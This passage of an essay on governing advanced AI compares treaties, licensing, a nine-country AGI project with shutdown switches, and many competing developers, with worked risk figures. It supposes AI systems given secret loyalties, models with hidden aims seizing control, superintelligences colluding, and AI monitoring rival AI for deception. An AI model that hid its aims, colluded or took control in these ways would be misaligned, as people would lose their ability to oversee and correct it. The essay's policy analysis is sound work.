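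This is a strong argument if the 10% is roughly right and the treaty would remove most of that risk. But the treaty also has serious drawbacks, several of which Scher and colleagues admit. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. The agreement would also create some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think fewer than the present course does. A council of two governments that can inspect every large data centre, forbid research and attack a project abroad could do alarming harm if it were badly designed or run. It would still be far from a singleton, because states would keep their own armies, taxes and laws on everything else.

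The limits would also need to fall over time. Better algorithms and data let developers get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a model trained just below the limit next year may be more dangerous than one trained just below the same limit today. As the limit falls, inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient in November 2025 but warned that progress could undermine it, and there has been a great deal of progress since then.

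Licensing is a milder form of central control, and governments could introduce it country by country. Companies would keep building frontier models, but a regulator would decide which ones met the required standard and could withdraw its approval. This would preserve competition and give the regulator a view of the whole industry. Scher and colleagues reject licensing as a defence against superintelligence because nobody, regulators included, knows how to align such a system. Licensing depends on testing, and no test exists for whether a superintelligence is aligned. Licensing looks much more useful for dangers that an inspector can test, such as whether a model helps amateurs to make a virus.

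### One project run by several countries

Other proposals would also centralise the building of advanced AI. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, has written on both sides of this question. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively supports a single project that several governments pay for and oversee. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

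The main attraction of a single controller is that a developer with no close rival can pause for a few months at the most dangerous stage, when AI has begun to improve itself quickly, to look for hidden aims or faulty safeguards. Companies in a race can't easily do this. An international project would also be less likely than an American government project to give one country, or one president, control of superintelligence.

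A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why that matters so much. By default, the project's governing board would decide which instructions the first AGI follows when its rules are unclear. If the AGI then became superintelligent before anyone caught up, the board would have a decisive advantage over every government. It would have become a world government that nobody voted for, and it alone would choose whether to hand the power back.

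Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* proposes an AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that governments set up to own the world's communications satellites. The paper argues that Intelsat proves countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. Nine countries would found the AGI project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would forbid other frontier AI training on their territory and hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

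The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI or whether to publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one. Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and its leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

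These last two measures guard against an American government taking the project for itself. They might work, but a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, and half the data centres would be in the United States. The other founders would need to act before American soldiers or engineers disabled the switches.

Most of humanity would have no vote at the start. Forethought defends this partly by arguing that going from one ruler to a coalition of a hundred million citizens increases the number of people represented a hundred million times, whereas going from several hundred million to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. This is a good reason to fear autocracy most, but it would be little comfort to the people of India, who would be living under a government they didn't choose. The plan does offer countries that stay out a share of the profits, cheap access and promises to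 respect their sovereignty. The arrangement would also be temporary, with a final settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

That deadline is sensible, since nobody knows how to design a permanent government for a world with superintelligence, but it requires the most powerful body in history to renegotiate its own powers on schedule.

### Coups and uncorrected mistakes

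Norbert Wiener's fear that a few people would use machines to rule the rest has a modern form. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can lose the paperwork. AI that replaced enough of these people would remove that check. The report describes three ways in which it might happen:

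- A head of state or company openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Someone gives AI systems a secret loyalty, which stays hidden while the systems spread through the army and the civil service.
- A small group gets exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

A single project makes all of this easier. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western AGI development into one project, probably in close partnership with the American government. Fewer outside experts would be able to find a secret loyalty. Without competitors, the project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse ones. The government and the project would also become less independent of each other, because there is only one president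 for all the leading developers to work with.

The project's founders could write rules against this, such as a ban on political lobbying or a requirement to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The note argues that rules are easier to abandon than competition. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival, but a monopoly can break its charter without penalty unless somebody can enforce it. The note tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

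Forethought's later support for an international project is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the project would include eight other founders with their own shutdown switches. That arrangement responds to this worry, although nobody has tested whether it would be enough.

The danger of a coup depends on the AI obeying someone. If nobody can align a superintelligence, it won't stay loyal to a dictator either, and it hardly matters which humans try to command it. People who fear AI takeover most therefore have a reason to worry less about concentrated power. But the two dangers can also make each other worse. Anyone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it with weapons and police work, which would make it easier for a system with its own aims to take control.

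A central controller could also do enormous damage through an honest mistake. When one state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere that does better. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would lack these correctives because "all the eggs are in one basket". A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason. A single AI project could similarly have several teams try different methods, but the same board would fund them all.

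### The case for many developers

Having several independent developers gives the public a choice and gives each developer a reason to look for the others' mistakes. A company gains by exposing a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model and by publishing safety research that makes the company look more responsible. Forethought calls this effect a race to the top. It works only if customers can tell which models are safer, and the record on that is mixed. Another company's warning led to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, but outsiders could not tell how serious the flaw was.

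Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue in *How AI Fails Us* that the field's usual aim, autonomous machines that outperform people, tends to shift power and decisions to an engineering elite. This objection to concentration doesn't depend on a coup or catastrophe. They would prefer AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation, which they think many different groups could build and direct.

Open-weight models spread control the furthest. A clinic that runs its own copy doesn't depend on a company's prices or a government's permission, and a coup leader can't cut it off by seizing a data centre. Researchers can also examine the model without asking its maker. But anyone with a copy is also free to strip out the safeguards.

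In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who criticised *AI 2027*, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, as a strategy for such a world. People would speed up the technologies that make defence easier than attack, rather than slow technology in general. These include vaccines and clean indoor air against new diseases, secure software against hackers, and better tools for checking what is true. If ordinary people and small countries can protect themselves, they have less need for a powerful authority to do it.

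The idea is attractive but incomplete. Many tools help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds flaws in software, for example, is equally useful to the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. Whoever gets such a tool first has an advantage, so someone still has to decide the order of access. In some fields, defence may also be much harder than attack, whatever anyone invents.

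If there are many AI systems, people can use them to check one another. One model can review another's code or monitor it for signs of deception. Two can argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that each exposes the other's lies. Both methods work better if unrelated teams built the models, which is an argument for having several developers. If two superintelligences that nobody could control came into conflict, people might still influence the result by siding with the better one. The chance of this is slim, because the two might join forces instead, as Colossus and Guardian do.

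### Racing and the risks of many AI systems

The obvious objection to having many developers is that they race, so a laboratory that pauses alone may lose its lead. Merging all the Western projects would remove most of the pressure on them to race each other, though teams inside a large project can compete too. Regulation could reduce that pressure without a merger.

A merger's effect on racing between countries is much less clear. Forethought points out that a single American project might gain a bigger lead over China by pooling chips, which would leave more time for caution. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the model's weights. And a government that had justified the merger by promising to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop when it needed to.

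AI systems can cause trouble together even if each one works properly. In a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lewis Hammond and colleagues divided these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two delivery robots built to avoid crashes may swerve the same way and collide. Two military systems with opposed goals may escalate a small incident faster than any officer can follow. Pricing programs at rival shops may learn to keep prices high together without being told to. Testing each system alone would find none of these faults, because they come from how the systems interact.

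A single controller would not necessarily avoid the problems that arise when AI agents interact, because copies of one model interact too. But it can impose common rules, such as a speed limit on automated trades or a record of which agent sent which message. Separate owners could also agree on such rules if they were willing, as internet engineers have done with technical standards.

### Institutions and resilience

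Most of the proposals for a single controller assume that the first superintelligence could overpower everyone within months. If so, it matters enormously who builds it, and any check has to be in place beforehand. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt this assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay published on 10 November to announce a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab.

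The essay sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives rate the power high and the obstacles low, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who agree that superintelligence would overcome any obstacle. People with the opposite view treat existing professions and regulations as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among the few who take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

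Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An executive may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. They accept the sceptic's point and ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe, which means changing regulators and hospitals as well as AI.

They think the pace of AI's effects depends on how fast people and organisations change, so the first company to build a remarkable model does not automatically rule the world. Courts, rivals and voters would have time to respond. They also expect very capable models to stay widely available, which makes it unwise to rely on keeping them out of the wrong hands. They want a range of defences, with alignment as only one of them, and they call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected.

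This kind of work is beginning to receive funding. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

The position fits an older argument by two of its writers, Narayanan and Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compared AI with electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues are now more interested in whether AI could automate AI research, and they are testing it. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Those results may soon be out of date, given how much research AI already does at the leading laboratories, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials as models improve.

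A single controller is mostly an unnecessary risk if their estimate of speed is right. But if change comes faster than they estimate, hospitals and courts won't have time to adapt, and resilience may not help much against a system far cleverer than its opponents. Nobody yet knows which is true, so it seems reckless to give up either the ability to stop a dangerous project or the ability to survive one.

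### One project compared with ten

Suppose, for illustration, that a single world project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, while ten separate projects would each have a 2% chance, perhaps because rivals keep finding one another's mistakes. If the ten risks are independent, the chance that all ten projects avoid disaster is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is therefore about 18%, more than three times the risk from the single project.

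Suppose also that with ten projects, the world can contain 80% of failures because the other nine are still working and can help. With only one project, nobody else has a comparable system, so no failures are contained. Each of the ten then has a 0.4% chance of an uncontained failure (a fifth of 2%). The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996<sup>10</sup>, or about 4%, which makes the ten projects together slightly safer than the one.

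| Arrangement | Chance of a disaster that nobody contains |
|---|---|
| One project at 5%, no containment | 5% |
| Ten independent projects at 2%, no containment | 18% |
| Ten independent projects at 2%, 80% containment | 4% |
| Ten independent projects at 5%, 80% containment | 10% |
| Ten projects at 2% that all share one flaw, no containment | 2% |

The result is sensitive to every assumption. Containment has to reach about 74% before the ten projects are as safe as the single one. If the world could contain even a quarter of the single project's failures, that project's risk would fall to 3.75% and it would again be the safer choice. Racing could also make each of the ten projects as dangerous as the single one, which would raise their combined risk to about 10% even with 80% containment.

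Ten identical projects can be safer than ten independent ones. Suppose all ten copy the same model and share its flaws, so that they fail together or not at all. The world then runs one 2% risk instead of ten, which is less than the 4% for independent projects, even though no sound project is left to contain a failure. Because variety adds ways to fail, independent projects are safer with these figures only when the chance of containing a failure is above about 90%.

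The table covers only accidents. If the single project also had a 3% chance of ending in a coup, its total risk would be nearly 8%. With ten projects, there is also some chance of a coup and some chance of a war between their owners.

Nobody knows the true values, and "80% contained" may be unrealistic for superintelligence. Containment probably varies by type of failure. Hospitals can survive a computer worm if they have prepared for it, but an AI system that has quietly gained control of an army would probably be harder to contain. This suggests that the best arrangement depends on the danger.

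### Centralising some functions and spreading others

Nuclear weapons already have a divided system of control. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that separate agreements set up the inspectorate, limited the spread of weapons and cut the superpowers' arsenals. Negotiators reached them over 35 years, and a failure in one set of talks didn't cancel the others. Cihon and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI, with modules that countries can join separately and rules that expire unless governments renew them.

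Tracking chips is a good candidate for one central body, since a single country that hides a large data centre can make the scheme fail for everyone. Many groups could work separately on defences, because one of them may succeed where the rest fail and a wasted grant does little damage. Everyday uses of AI could also be left to many groups, since a mistake in one hospital needn't be repeated in others.

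Governments could share the power to stop a model. Suppose nine of them each have a switch, as in Forethought's plan, and each has a 60% chance of noticing a real emergency and acting in time. If any one of them can stop the model alone, the chance that at least one does so is above 99.9%. But if each also has a 5% chance every year of pressing the switch by mistake or out of spite, the chance of at least one needless shutdown a year is 37%. Hospitals and power companies that relied on the model would soon demand that the switches be removed.

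Requiring two of the nine governments to agree reduces the chance of a needless shutdown to about 7%, and they would still stop the model in 99.6% of real emergencies. This again assumes that the governments judge independently, which they wouldn't if they all relied on the same monitoring software.

Restarting a model, or publishing its weights, should need much wider agreement than stopping it. People can reverse a mistaken shutdown the following week, with some losses, but they can't recall a published model. Forethought's plan therefore requires six of the nine founders to consent before the project publishes one.
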